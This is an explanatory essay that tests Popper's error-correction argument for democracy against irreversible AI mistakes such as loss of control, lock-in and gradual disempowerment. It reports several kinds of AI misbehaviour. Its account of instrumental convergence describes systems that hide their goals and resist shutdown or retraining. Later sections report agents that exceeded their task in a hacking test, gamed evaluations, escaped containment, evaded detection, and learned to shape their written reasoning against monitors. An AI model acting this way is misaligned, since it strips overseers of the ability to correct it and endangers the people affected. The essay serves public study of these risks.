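# Irreversible mistakes and the error-correction argument for democratic control of advanced AI

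## What is the error-correction argument for democracy, and how is it applied to AI?

The error-correction argument defends democracy on the grounds that it can detect mistakes, remove those responsible and change course. It does not assume that voters are wise or that the people have a right to rule. The philosopher of science Karl Popper gave the argument its standard form in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He used "open society" to mean one whose members can criticise their institutions and rulers and change them peacefully.

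Writers on artificial intelligence have since borrowed the argument. They reason that governments and companies will make mistakes with advanced AI (roughly, systems that match or surpass people at most intellectual work), so the societies best at noticing and correcting mistakes should be in charge of it. This reasoning suits recoverable mistakes, which may do great harm but leave a society able to notice them and change course. Some researchers fear that AI could also lead to an irreversible mistake, after which nobody would be both able and free to correct it within any period that matters. Writers disagree about how strong the argument is if those researchers are right.

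### Popper's question

Popper thought political philosophers should ask how a society can organise its institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He considered this more practical than the question "Who should rule?", which philosophers from Plato to Marx had asked. Someone who answers that the best, the wisest, the workers or the people should rule still has no plan for when the chosen ruler governs badly. *Politics between philosophy and polemics* (Cornelissen, 2014) sets out Popper's reasons for dropping the older question. Good rulers are hard to find, so it is sensible to prepare for bad ones while hoping for better. Any theory of unlimited sovereignty also contains a paradox. If the people hold all power, they may use it to install a tyrant, and a believer in popular sovereignty then has to accept its end.

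In *On the Theory of Democracy*, published in Der Spiegel in 1987, Karl Popper recognised only two forms of state: those whose people can get rid of a government without bloodshed, and those whose people cannot. Under this definition, a state's name and trappings do not matter. Britain and Denmark were good examples of democracies although they kept their monarchs, while the German Democratic Republic was not a democracy. It also matters little who governs, as long as the people can dismiss them.

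A year later, Popper (1988) wrote of the majority vote in *From the archives*, an essay for *The Economist*, "We do not even say that it will usually be right." He admired the Athenians for knowing that a majority could be wrong. They used ostracism to exile popular leaders without a trial or any finding of guilt, purely as a precaution against what a popular vote might do.

Even if majorities are often wrong, their power to dismiss a government can improve how they are governed. It gives the government a strong incentive to keep voters content, and after a defeat the losing party has to ask what it got wrong. For this reason Popper preferred two-party systems to proportional representation, under which each partner in a coalition can disown the result and no party has to accept the blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* objects that he ignored divided government in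 the United States, where one party often holds the presidency and the other a chamber of Congress, so voters have the same trouble assigning blame. The objection is fair, and it weakens his case for two-party systems more than his theory. But it shows that the theory works only if voters can tell who was responsible for an error.

Voters also learn from a policy's harm only after it has happened. Popper wanted election day to be a "Day of Judgment", and he thought ordinary people were qualified to judge because they had "lived through a party's period of power" and felt its effects. This form of correction assumes that voters survive the policy they are judging.

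### Small steps

Popper's second argument concerns the size of mistakes. He made it in a 1940 lecture, "Ideal and Reality in Society", which leontrolski's blog post *Karl Popper on rewrites* (2022) reproduces as a warning against rewriting software from scratch. The lecture contrasts two kinds of reformer. The utopian engineer designs an ideal society and then rebuilds everything to match. The piecemeal engineer looks for the worst present evils and changes one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the arbitration courts.

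The claim that democracies detect errors sooner has its root in Popper's objection to utopian planning, which is mainly about information. Rebuilding a whole society requires a strong central power and inconveniences a great many people for a long time. The planners will therefore hear endless complaints, and to get anything done they must suppress the unreasonable ones. In doing so they inevitably suppress reasonable ones too, and then they have no way to find out whether the plan is working as they intended. Even a benevolent dictator has this problem, because people under authoritarian rule learn not to criticise, and he can't learn what his measures have led to from his good intentions alone.

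Popper thought that small reforms avoid this problem. When a plan for a single institution goes wrong, "the damage is not very great, and a re-adjustment not very difficult", so reformers can adjust the plan and try again. They can also see what caused what. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (quoted in an essay on the economics site Econlib), Popper writes that the piecemeal engineer compares the expected results with the actual ones and refuses any reform so complex that it "makes it impossible for him to disentangle causes and effects". Popper also argued that people agree more readily about present suffering than about a distant ideal, so they are more likely to settle small reforms by compromise than by force. He modeled this approach on his view of science, in which researchers propose a theory, look for its errors, and replace it with a better one that they test in turn.

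Popper anticipated the objection that if mechanical engineers can plan entire factories on paper, social engineers should be able to plan entire societies. He answered that mechanical engineers can do this because they have already made all kinds of mistakes on earlier and smaller machines. Large designs work only within the range of that experience. A manufacturer does not put a new engine into production from a drawing alone, however expert the draughtsman.

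Popper's method of trial and error depends on the errors being small enough. He said that only by changing one institution at a time can we make mistakes and learn from them "without risking repercussions of a gravity that must endanger the will to future reforms". The danger he had in mind was that a public badly hurt by a mistake would lose the will to try again. He took for granted that the public would still exist and be free to try.

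Popper treated politics as a series of experiments, with one partial exception for dictatorship, because trying it would destroy the means of ending it. He held that people living under a tyranny in most cases cannot get rid of it, and he concluded that no majority, however large, should have the right to abandon the rule of law that lets them dismiss a government.

### From Mill and Tocqueville to Harari

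John Stuart Mill defended freedom as a way of dealing with error before Popper did. In *On Liberty* (1859), he asked why human opinion and conduct are on the whole as sensible as they are, given how badly most people judge any hard question. His answer was that man's "errors are corrigible". Man is "capable of rectifying his mistakes, by discussion and experience. Not by experience alone." People have to argue about what an experience means before they can learn from it. They can also discuss a plan before anyone carries it out, and so find its flaws without first suffering a disaster.

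Alexis de Tocqueville, the French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, came closer to the political argument. In the first volume of *Democracy in America* (1835), he did not rate the wisdom of American voters or officials very highly. He thought the Americans' great privilege lay, in Henry Reeve's translation, in "being able to repair the faults they may commit". But he added in the same passage that a democracy gets at the truth only through experience, and that many peoples would perish while they waited for the results of their errors. Elsewhere in the book he attributed part of the Americans' good fortune to geography, since they had no powerful neighbours and little reason to fear a great war or conquest. If Tocqueville is right, a country's ability to repair its mistakes depends on how dangerous its surroundings are as well as on its constitution.

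The historian Yuval Noah Harari has done the most to bring this line of thought to general readers concerned about AI. His *Nexus* (2024) is a history of information networks, by which he means the webs of stories, documents and now computers that hold large societies together. Its central idea is the self-correcting mechanism, the means by which an institution finds and admits its own errors. Scientific institutions have strong self-correcting mechanisms because a researcher can make a career by showing that an established theory is false. Institutions that claim to possess an infallible text have weak ones because admitting a core error would undermine their authority. Harari applies the same distinction to governments. In a dictatorship, information flows to a centre that nobody may contradict. In a democracy, it also flows between courts, newspapers, universities, companies and voters,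 all of which may treat the centre as fallible.

Harari thinks AI makes such mechanisms more necessary. A printing press could not decide which books to print, whereas AI systems can make decisions and produce new ideas, and they keep changing after release. Legislators therefore cannot foresee everything that will go wrong and write the rules once, so they need institutions that keep monitoring AI and can revise earlier decisions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has made a related case for democratic control of the technology.

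Yet in *Nexus*, Harari, the best-known advocate of self-correction in the age of AI, also doubts that there will be room for the kind of correction that the twentieth century needed. Optimists often point out that people feared the machines of the Industrial Revolution too, and that life eventually got better. Harari replies that nobody in the nineteenth century knew how to build a decent industrial society, so humanity had to find out by experiment. Those experiments included modern imperialism, Stalinism and Nazism, and the world wars came with them. Humanity survived these failures and learned from them, but Harari warns that it may not survive another round now that it has AI and nuclear weapons.

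### The argument, premise by premise

None of these writers lays the argument out formally, and it helps to do so. In its application to AI it runs like this:

1. All rulers make mistakes, elected ones included.
2. Democracies detect mistakes sooner than other states, because people can complain in public and rulers cannot easily silence them.
3. Democracies can then change course, and can remove those responsible without violence.
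4. The mistake leaves them able to do so.
5. Therefore democracies should lead in advanced AI.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise. The second and third are claims about how governments behave, and they hold better in some fields than in others. The essay on Econlib gives a reason to doubt them, borrowing the terms "kind" and "wicked" learning environments from the journalist David Epstein. In a kind environment, feedback is quick and accurate and the rules stay the same, while in a wicked one feedback may be late, misleading or missing. The essay argues that American health care is the product of the piecemeal repair Popper recommended, with each fix creating a problem for the next, and that nearly everyone thinks the resulting system is seriously flawed. A democracy can be free to correct itself and still learn slowly. This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because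 a dictatorship faces the same poor feedback and has fewer people free to point it out.

The conclusion in the fifth line does not follow from Popper's premises alone. His theory is about how to constitute a state, and it does not directly address which state should be the first to hold a powerful technology. The argument must also assume that somebody will lead in AI whatever happens, and that the leader's mistakes will fall on everyone else. "Lead" is ambiguous too. It could mean building the most capable systems first or governing them best, and the premises give more support to the second reading.

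Unlike the other three premises, the fourth, that the mistake can be corrected, is about the mistake and the world in which it happens, so evidence about the virtues of democracy cannot establish it. It is true by definition for recoverable mistakes and false for irreversible ones. Popper made it a condition of his method, Tocqueville counted it as a national privilege, and Harari fears that it will soon fail. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error is not a workable way to deal with risks to humanity's existence. If the fourth premise is false for some mistakes with AI, the argument's conclusion does not follow for those mistakes, even if the first three premises are true. A democracy might recognize such a mistake sooner than any other government and still be unable to correct it. The rest of the dispute depends on how far this premise holds.

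### Problems that do not come in pieces

Popper sought to keep the fourth premise true by keeping the steps small. This works only if the problem can be divided into small steps, an assumption that Alexander (2024) challenges while otherwise siding with Popper. In *We can work it out*, the closing part of a book defending the open society, Alexander argues that Popper offered a false choice between mending one institution and rebuilding all of them. A third option is to work on a set of problems together when they are so entangled that a remedy for one changes the others. Alexander calls this multifaceted social engineering and gives as examples Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after 1945. Both men had a picture of the society they wanted, but neither tried to plan every detail of it.

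Alexander treats the Soviet economy as a long natural experiment in total planning, and he thinks its results support Popper's case against the utopians. For example, if the plan called for 1,000 coffins and only 800 people died, workers still had to make all 1,000.

His case against purely piecemeal reform uses the idea of a fitness landscape, from evolutionary biology. Each point on the landscape is a possible combination of policies, and its height represents how well a society does with that combination. A reformer who takes only small uphill steps will get stuck on top of the nearest hill, even if there is a much higher one across the valley. To reach the higher hill, a society must change several things at once and accept that life may get worse for a while.

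Popper has a partial defence. Cornelissen notes that he later conceded he had put no limit on the scope of a piecemeal reform, and that he moved the distinction to the reformer's attitude. The piecemeal engineer keeps an open mind about how large a change is needed, while the utopian has decided beforehand that everything must change. On that reading, the New Deal could count as piecemeal. But this defence weakens his argument, because the experiments' small scale made their failures harmless, and an open mind does not reduce the damage when a large reform goes wrong. The distinction is also hard to apply in practice. In the 1940 lecture, Popper counted Russia among the places where piecemeal methods had succeeded, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal when he wrote his two major attacks on utopian planning.

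The criticism matters for AI because some decisions divide easily into small steps and others do not. A hospital can practise piecemeal engineering by trying a diagnostic system on one ward and switching it off if it performs badly. It is harder to isolate the decision about how fast to develop the most capable systems. That decision depends on what rival companies and states are doing, how well developers can keep their systems secure, and whether anyone can verify a promise to slow down, and a change in any one of these affects the others. A country also cannot use a small trial to find out how it would fare alongside machines that outperform its whole government, because a trial with systems capable enough to answer the question would no longer be small.

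Alexander's method at least suits problems of that kind, but it also relies on a version of the fourth premise. A society that accepts worse conditions for a time in order to reach better ones assumes that it can get out of them again. Americans and Britons could do so in the 1930s and 1940s because voters kept the power to dismiss Roosevelt and did dismiss Attlee. If some mistakes are irreversible, large coordinated changes would lead to one sooner, and small steps are safe only for people who can recognize the danger before they reach it.

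## What could make an AI mistake impossible to correct?

The fourth premise fails for any mistake that leaves nobody able to correct it. Bostrom gave the standard account of such mistakes in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. People can rebuild or adapt after an endurable disaster, however terrible, while a terminal one kills its victims or cripples them permanently. Bostrom called a risk existential if it is both global and terminal, and held that such risks offer "no opportunity to learn from errors".

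He set the threshold high, counting a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from either. He also observed that people learned to handle danger through repeated disasters, such as epidemics, wars and industrial accidents, and that they may misjudge a danger with no precedent. He acknowledged in a footnote that people have experienced milder versions of some existential risks, such as the impacts of smaller meteors, and can learn from those, but he thought most of the serious risks had no such precedent.

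Bostrom holds that a risk can be existential even if the catastrophe was impossible all along. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but people have to act on their best estimate at the time. With AI, too, a society will usually have to decide whether to treat a mistake as irreversible before anyone knows whether it is.

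Bostrom revised his classification in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which describes four forms of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Humanity may die out. It may survive but stagnate permanently below the level of technology it could have reached. It may reach that level in a form that is badly and permanently flawed, or reach it in a good form but later ruin its prospects. People could remain alive, and perhaps even comfortable, in all of these cases except extinction.

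These categories describe outcomes, but to test the error-correction argument we also need to know what has happened to the people who might have corrected the mistake. They may be dead, or alive but no longer able to change anything. They may also keep some formal power but no longer want to use it, or no longer notice that they need to. Researchers have described how advanced AI could lead to each of these conditions, although the routes overlap and one could lead to another.

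### Sudden loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. In 2002, Bostrom gave the example of a superintelligent machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

Developers train an AI system and then check how it behaves, rather than writing its goals line by line. It may therefore acquire goals they did not intend, and the checks may not reveal them. If the system can plan over long periods, it has reason to keep running, gain resources and prevent interference, because these help with almost any goal. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) uses this thesis, known as instrumental convergence, to identify the most dangerous form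 of loss of control. Switching the system off or retraining it would frustrate its goal, so a capable enough system would conceal the goal or act to prevent the correction. If it succeeded on a large enough scale, people could not regain control. They might not survive either, because the system might treat them as an obstacle or use up what they need to live.

An AI system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. It also differs from the mistakes that governments usually make. A bad law may have powerful supporters, but the law itself does nothing to prevent its repeal.

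Stix and colleagues (2025), whose scheme Uuk and colleagues report, rank cases of loss of control by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the consequences. "Bounded" loss of control causes severe harm that people can still interrupt, so the mistake is recoverable. Only "strict" loss of control, which is both severe and persistent, could be irreversible.

### A government that nobody can remove

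AI systems that work exactly as intended might also help a ruling group make its power permanent. Past regimes have ended because rulers aged and died, foreign armies invaded, or new technologies and social changes undermined them. Rulers also depended on officials and soldiers who had desires of their own. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove most of these limits. They define AGI as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

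"AGI and Lock-in" describes how an institution could keep its aims from changing. Its founders would first record those aims in great detail, for instance in AI systems that could apply them to new situations. Digital error correction would keep the record intact, and copies in many places would survive any local accident. The founders would then hand the institution's work to AI systems and guard against gradual changes in those systems' aims. In a hard case, the institution could consult a fresh copy of the original system or take a majority vote among many copies. If it also had military and economic dominance, it could watch everyone closely enough to stop a rival from arising. The paper concludes that such an institution could pursue its aims for at least millions of years.

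Such an institution would be extremely good at correcting departures from its founders' aims, but nobody could correct the aims themselves. This is lock-in, a state of affairs that has become practically impossible to change. Some people want democracies to build advanced AI first partly because they fear that a dictatorship might achieve lock-in.

Lock-in could also preserve democracy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman include continued democratic decision-making among the aims they list. Popper wanted something similar on a smaller scale when he denied majorities the right to abandon the rule of law. A society that fixes its policies cannot correct itself, but it still can if it fixes only the procedure for changing them.

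The paper claims only that lock-in is feasible. It also makes three large assumptions: that AGI exists, that somebody has solved the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend), and that the institution is dominant. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, concedes in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that his own treatment of lock-in is "pretty hand-wavy". Forecasts about millions of years are reasonable to doubt, but a much shorter lock-in would also defeat the error-correction argument. If nobody could remove a government for two hundred years, no citizen alive at the start would live to see its mistakes corrected.

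Progress on alignment would make people less likely to lose control of AI, but it would also help a would-be tyrant lock in power by providing AI systems to serve as the loyal officials and soldiers that earlier tyrants lacked.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the idea that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need people. This dependence is a less visible means of control than voting or consumer choice, but it may matter more, since a state that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content. States funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

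AI could weaken this dependence through a series of ordinary decisions. A company replaces some of its staff with AI because its competitors are doing the same. It could rehire them next year at some cost, but young people see the jobs disappearing and stop training for them, so over time there are fewer people to hire. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and markets respond less to what they want. The government comes to draw its revenue from AI companies instead of workers, and those companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Officials let AI systems draft and administer the rules, partly because rival states gain an advantage by doing so. Automated police and armies contain fewer people who might refuse an order. Elections continue, but voters have little leverage over a government that relies less on their taxes, labor and cooperation.

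In principle, people could reverse any of these changes. Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless call the result "effectively irreversible", because each reversal depends on support that the other changes have weakened. For example, citizens who want to restrain AI companies need a state that answers to them, and a state that wants to protect human jobs still has to keep up with rivals that don't. Even a sensible remedy, such as government support for everyone whom AI has put out of work, can add to the problem by making citizens depend more than ever on a state that no longer depends on them. In the worst case, people could not obtain enough land, energy or food in an economy that had stopped producing for them.

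The process would also be hard to notice. For much of it, the economy might grow quickly, crime might fall and public services might improve. Popper wanted voters to judge a government by their experience under it, and by that test they would have good reason to re-elect their governments. By the time they felt the harm, they might no longer be able to act on it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds both this picture and a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh too mechanical. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, many smaller harms from AI erode society's resilience until it collapses. Both accounts include feedback that makes the harm worse but none that slows it. Real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. Jedlička thinks that expecting very advanced AI could by itself cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

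Jedlička gives good reason to doubt that people would drift into powerlessness without resisting, but less reason to think they would succeed. They would have to succeed while they still had labour to withdraw and governments still needed their taxes, and Jedlička counts path dependence and lock-in among the social mechanisms that will shape the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues have described a pressure towards powerlessness, but nobody yet knows how strong the counterpressure will be.

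### Reversible for whom, and how quickly?

Gradual disempowerment is hard to classify because reversibility is a matter of degree. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) defines irreversible decisions as those with a large expected cost of reversal, which may be physical, strategic, legal, financial or political. By this definition, going back gets harder as a society slowly hands its affairs to AI, and the process becomes irreversible when nobody has the means to go back.

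A mistake can also be correctable even when the act itself can't be undone. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can't recall the copies others have downloaded. But as long as society survives the consequences, it can build defences, change the law and decide differently next time.

Time matters as much as cost. An institution can correct an error only if

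detection time + decision time + action time < time until the damage becomes permanent.

Voters in most democracies can dismiss their government every four or five years. A court may need months to hear a case, though a judge can issue an emergency order much faster. An engineer monitoring a system may be able to shut it down in seconds. If an error becomes permanent within a week, voters can't correct it and the legislature probably can't either, even though the engineer could have stopped it. The power to remove rulers doesn't help against errors that fast, so a democracy has to rely on people and safeguards it put in place beforehand.

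AI may leave less time to correct mistakes. Shu and Wei point out that nuclear energy and heavy industry spread slowly because they needed plants, specialists and supply chains, whereas organisations can copy software and build it into their work at little cost. They also show how small risks add up. If each action by an AI system independently has a probability *p* of causing an irreversible loss, the probability of at least one such loss in *N* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a one-in-a-million risk per action, the probability of at least one such loss in a million actions is about 63%.

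The arithmetic is standard, but the conclusion assumes that *p* never falls below some minimum, however good the safeguards become. It also assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful because copies of the same model share the same flaws. For a given *p*, shared flaws make it less likely that anything goes wrong in a particular period. But when something does go wrong, it may happen in many places at once, which makes it harder to contain.

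### Does alignment have to work the first time?

These are possibilities, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI developers will make an irreversible mistake if they continue on their present course.

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into the periods before and after a system could overpower humanity. In the earlier period, developers can get alignment wrong, study the failure and try again. In the later period, a serious failure kills everyone. Developers gain all their experience in the earlier period, but their methods have to keep working in the later one, on systems that are more capable than any they have studied and that could, for the first time, resist successfully. Alignment must therefore work on the first critical attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this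 to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but cannot reach for repairs after launch.

Popper made the related point that large engineering designs work only within the range of earlier experience. For Yudkowsky and Soares, the first system able to overpower humanity is outside that range by definition. Their argument depends on a fairly sharp boundary between the periods before and after such a system exists. It also depends on the later failures being different in important ways from those developers have already seen. Critics question both assumptions.

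Many developers expect to see smaller failures first and learn from them what to fix. Something like this happened in 2026 at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. During a test of hacking abilities, some AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted the agents' internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests, and then resumed most of the work. The mistake was small enough for AISI to correct after the fact.

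Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers learn from such failures but doubt that the lessons will carry over to much more capable systems. Their doubt is reasonable, because developers can fix only the failures they find. Training a model until the visible failures stop may remove the underlying fault, or it may leave faults that the tests cannot detect.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the sharp boundary. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish the invention of AI methods from their adoption, which they expect to take decades because organisations have to change how they work, as factories did when they moved from steam to electricity. They also argue that intelligence is not the same as power. People decide what an AI system may control, and they tend to decide slowly where mistakes are dangerous. If Narayanan and Kapoor are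 right, society will encounter AI's faults one application at a time, which fits the piecemeal approach to reform that Popper favoured.

This describes hospitals and courts better than it describes AI companies. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that people are already using AI to accelerate AI research and development. A developer can use a new model on its own computers long before the rest of the economy adopts it, so a failure there could happen before slower institutions start using the model. Gradual disempowerment requires no sudden jump, so it could also happen if adoption is slow, though people would have more time to respond if they saw the need.

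Staged release is a third safeguard. Developers can give a new model to their own staff and a few outside testers before releasing it to the public, so that they find faults while few people are exposed. This helps with faults that appear early, but it helps less if a model behaves well in tests and differently afterwards. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and some find loopholes in the tests, according to AI Governance Tracker's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which was published in February with contributions from over 100 independent experts.

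Uuk and colleagues are less sure. In the studies they reviewed, the evidence was slightly against models having situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. But they warn that this result depends unusually heavily on how strictly one scores the studies. The models also dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so the more recent report is probably the better guide to current models.

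### Can people still see what the models are doing?

The direct evidence for loss of control is limited. According to AI Governance Tracker, the international report concluded that the systems of early 2026 lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas. Uuk and colleagues examined properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation and called the evidence "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean the risk is small. Most of the studies used artificial settings, and none gave strong grounds for predicting real-world behavior.

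The evidence is clearer on whether people would notice a system going wrong. AISI defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Much of it depends on chain of thought, the written reasoning that recent models often produce before they answer or act. A person or another AI system can read this reasoning for signs of trouble. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called the method promising but possibly fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

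OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two ways that monitoring a model's written reasoning could fail. The model might solve hard problems without writing its reasoning down, or it might control what the written reasoning shows. The paper found that models that predict text better after initial training are also better at reasoning silently. Later training by reward, or on text from other models, can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. These two abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but OpenAI expects both trends to make more intelligent models harder to monitor this way.

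AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026) similarly concluded, from expert interviews and a literature review, that the foundations of current oversight were likely to erode unless developers and others intervened. By December, the institute had results from its own tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. Developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, so AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls oversight "ever more critical".

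The decline in monitorability weakens the replies to Yudkowsky and Soares, even if the models that are hard to monitor aren't trying to escape control. People can learn from smaller failures only if they notice them and can work out what happened, and a staged release reveals only the faults that somebody can see. Real-time monitoring was also one of the safeguards AISI added after its own incident.

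The international report calls the resulting problem for policymakers an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Waiting is especially risky when a mistake would be irreversible, because the data may come too late to prevent it. Uuk and colleagues point out that researchers may have no responsible way to test the most dangerous properties under realistic conditions.

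## Which parts of the argument survive if the first mistake may be the last?

Democracies have three advantages in dealing with mistakes, which the error-correction argument usually treats as one. The first is correction after the fact, when people respond to harm by, for example, voting out a government or repealing a law. The second is criticism in advance, when people find the flaw in a plan before anyone carries it out, through dissent, review, argument or veto. The third is learning from lesser failures, when a society uses the mistakes it has survived to avoid worse ones.

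An irreversible mistake cannot be corrected afterward, and it also removes much of the deterrent that elections provide. Governments avoid harming voters partly because they will have to face them later. A government that gambles with human survival and loses will never face them, and one that has made its own rule permanent has no reason to fear them. Voters can still dismiss a government for taking the gamble if they act before it goes wrong. They would then be using their votes to criticize a policy in advance, which requires more of them than Popper did, because they would have to judge a danger that nobody has experienced instead of a government they have lived under.

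Gradual disempowerment leaves more room, because correction after the fact fails only when enough small steps have accumulated.

Criticism in advance survives because it happens before the mistake. It works only if the critics know about the plan and have some way to stop it, and if argument or a safe test can expose the flaw. The public normally learns which critics to trust by seeing who turns out to be right, but this is harder when the mistake would be irreversible. If a government heeds a warning, nobody can easily tell whether it was sound, because nothing happens. Nobody may be left to give the critics credit if the government ignores a sound warning. People can therefore judge critics only by their record on smaller dangers.

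Lesser failures serve as those smaller dangers if they share causes with the irreversible mistake and people find out about them. AI developers had several such failures in 2026. Yoshua Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks. Even with a free press, the public may not hear of such failures, because a private company can keep them secret unless the law requires disclosure. Nichols's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) reports that an open letter in October asked for AI breaches to be made public.

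### Popper on criticism in advance

Popper thought that people can learn from their errors without suffering the consequences. In a 1977 lecture in Cambridge on Darwin and natural selection, he pointed out that an animal with a false expectation about the world may die of it, whereas we can let our theories "die in our stead" by putting our expectations into words and criticising them.

Popper develops this idea less in his account of democracy than in his account of science. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he emphasised checks and balances and hoped that public opinion would become more rational by adopting the scientific habit of critical discussion. But he gave relatively little thought to how to design institutions that would prevent rulers from doing too much harm. Anyone who wants to apply the error-correction argument to irreversible mistakes therefore has to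 work out the part of his politics that he developed least.

Scientists often refute a theory with an experiment, usually one much smaller than the thing the theory describes. But if the only realistic test of a plan is to carry it out, its critics have to rely on argument, simulation and experience with smaller cases, any of which may miss the fault.

### Bengio's argument for many interpretations

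*AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, contains the best case for criticism before AI mistakes happen. It concerns rogue AI, meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them to. Bengio thought regulation would reduce the danger but not eliminate it, because some countries would have weak rules, companies and armies would skimp on safety to keep up with rivals, and the rules might arrive too late. He therefore wanted a "Plan B", research on AI systems that could defend humanity against rogue ones, and he had to explain who should do that research.

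Bengio gave two reasons for thinking that authoritarian regimes would make unsafe decisions about powerful AI. Such a regime is likely to care mostly about keeping or extending its own power, so it has less reason to look for dangers to everyone else. A dictator may also act quickly on a firm belief that nobody has challenged. Bengio compared this to maximum-likelihood machine learning, which uses only the interpretation that best fits the data. He thought democratic decision-making was more like Bayesian inference, which combines all the plausible interpretations, weighting each by its probability.

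Suppose, for example, that the evidence leaves a 90% probability that a new AI system is safe and a 10% probability that it will cause a catastrophe. Releasing a safe system gains 1 unit of value, and a catastrophe loses 100. Someone who acts only on the likelier interpretation of the evidence expects to gain 1 unit, so they release the system. If they weighed both interpretations, they would expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 units and hold it back.

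An overconfident decision-maker can learn from a recoverable mistake and do better next time. After an irreversible mistake, the new evidence comes too late, so the less likely interpretation can affect the decision only if the decision-maker considers it beforehand. Bengio's argument, unlike the argument from elections, therefore still applies when the first mistake may be the last.

Bengio argued that if a single democratic country controlled the most advanced AI and its democracy then collapsed, all of humanity could be in danger. He therefore proposed a network of nonprofit labs in several democracies, independent of any government and funded largely with public money. Their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance. The labs would try different approaches and share their progress. If one lab created a rogue AI, it would face several well-behaved ones that were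 at least as capable, so no single lab's error would decide the outcome. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the labs and work with a global body that set safety standards for all countries, including undemocratic ones.

### Do democracies really decide this way?

Bengio offered an analogy but no evidence about how democracies behave. Voting isn't Bayesian. If 60 of 100 legislators are sure that a system is safe and 40 are sure that it will be catastrophic, a majority vote releases it, and the minority's view has no effect on the result. Checks and balances come closer to what he had in mind, since a court, a second chamber or an independent regulator can stop a plan because of a worry that most people don't share. They are crude, because a veto gives the minority's worry full weight, whereas a Bayesian would give it 40%. But where the danger is very large, a veto and a Bayesian calculation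 will often lead to the same decision.

The analogy is weakest for secret decisions, and Bengio argued that the labs should keep their defensive methods confidential, because bad actors or a rogue AI could use published work to get around the defences. He also wanted the labs to withhold any advances in AI capabilities that came out of the research, comparing this to how countries handle military research. The public could not then criticise the work most likely to lead to an irreversible mistake. The labs could review one another's work, which is better than no review, but the reviewers would be a small group of specialists with similar training.

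Democracies have handled dangerous technology in this way before. The United States built the atomic bomb without telling its voters or most of Congress, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. Even fewer people take part when a decision must be made quickly. An American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent, and might have only minutes to decide during an attack. One person's reading of the evidence would then determine what a democracy does, much as it would in a dictatorship. Citizens and legislators can still argue beforehand about who should hold such powers and under what conditions, but the person who applies those rules in a crisis may misread the evidence.

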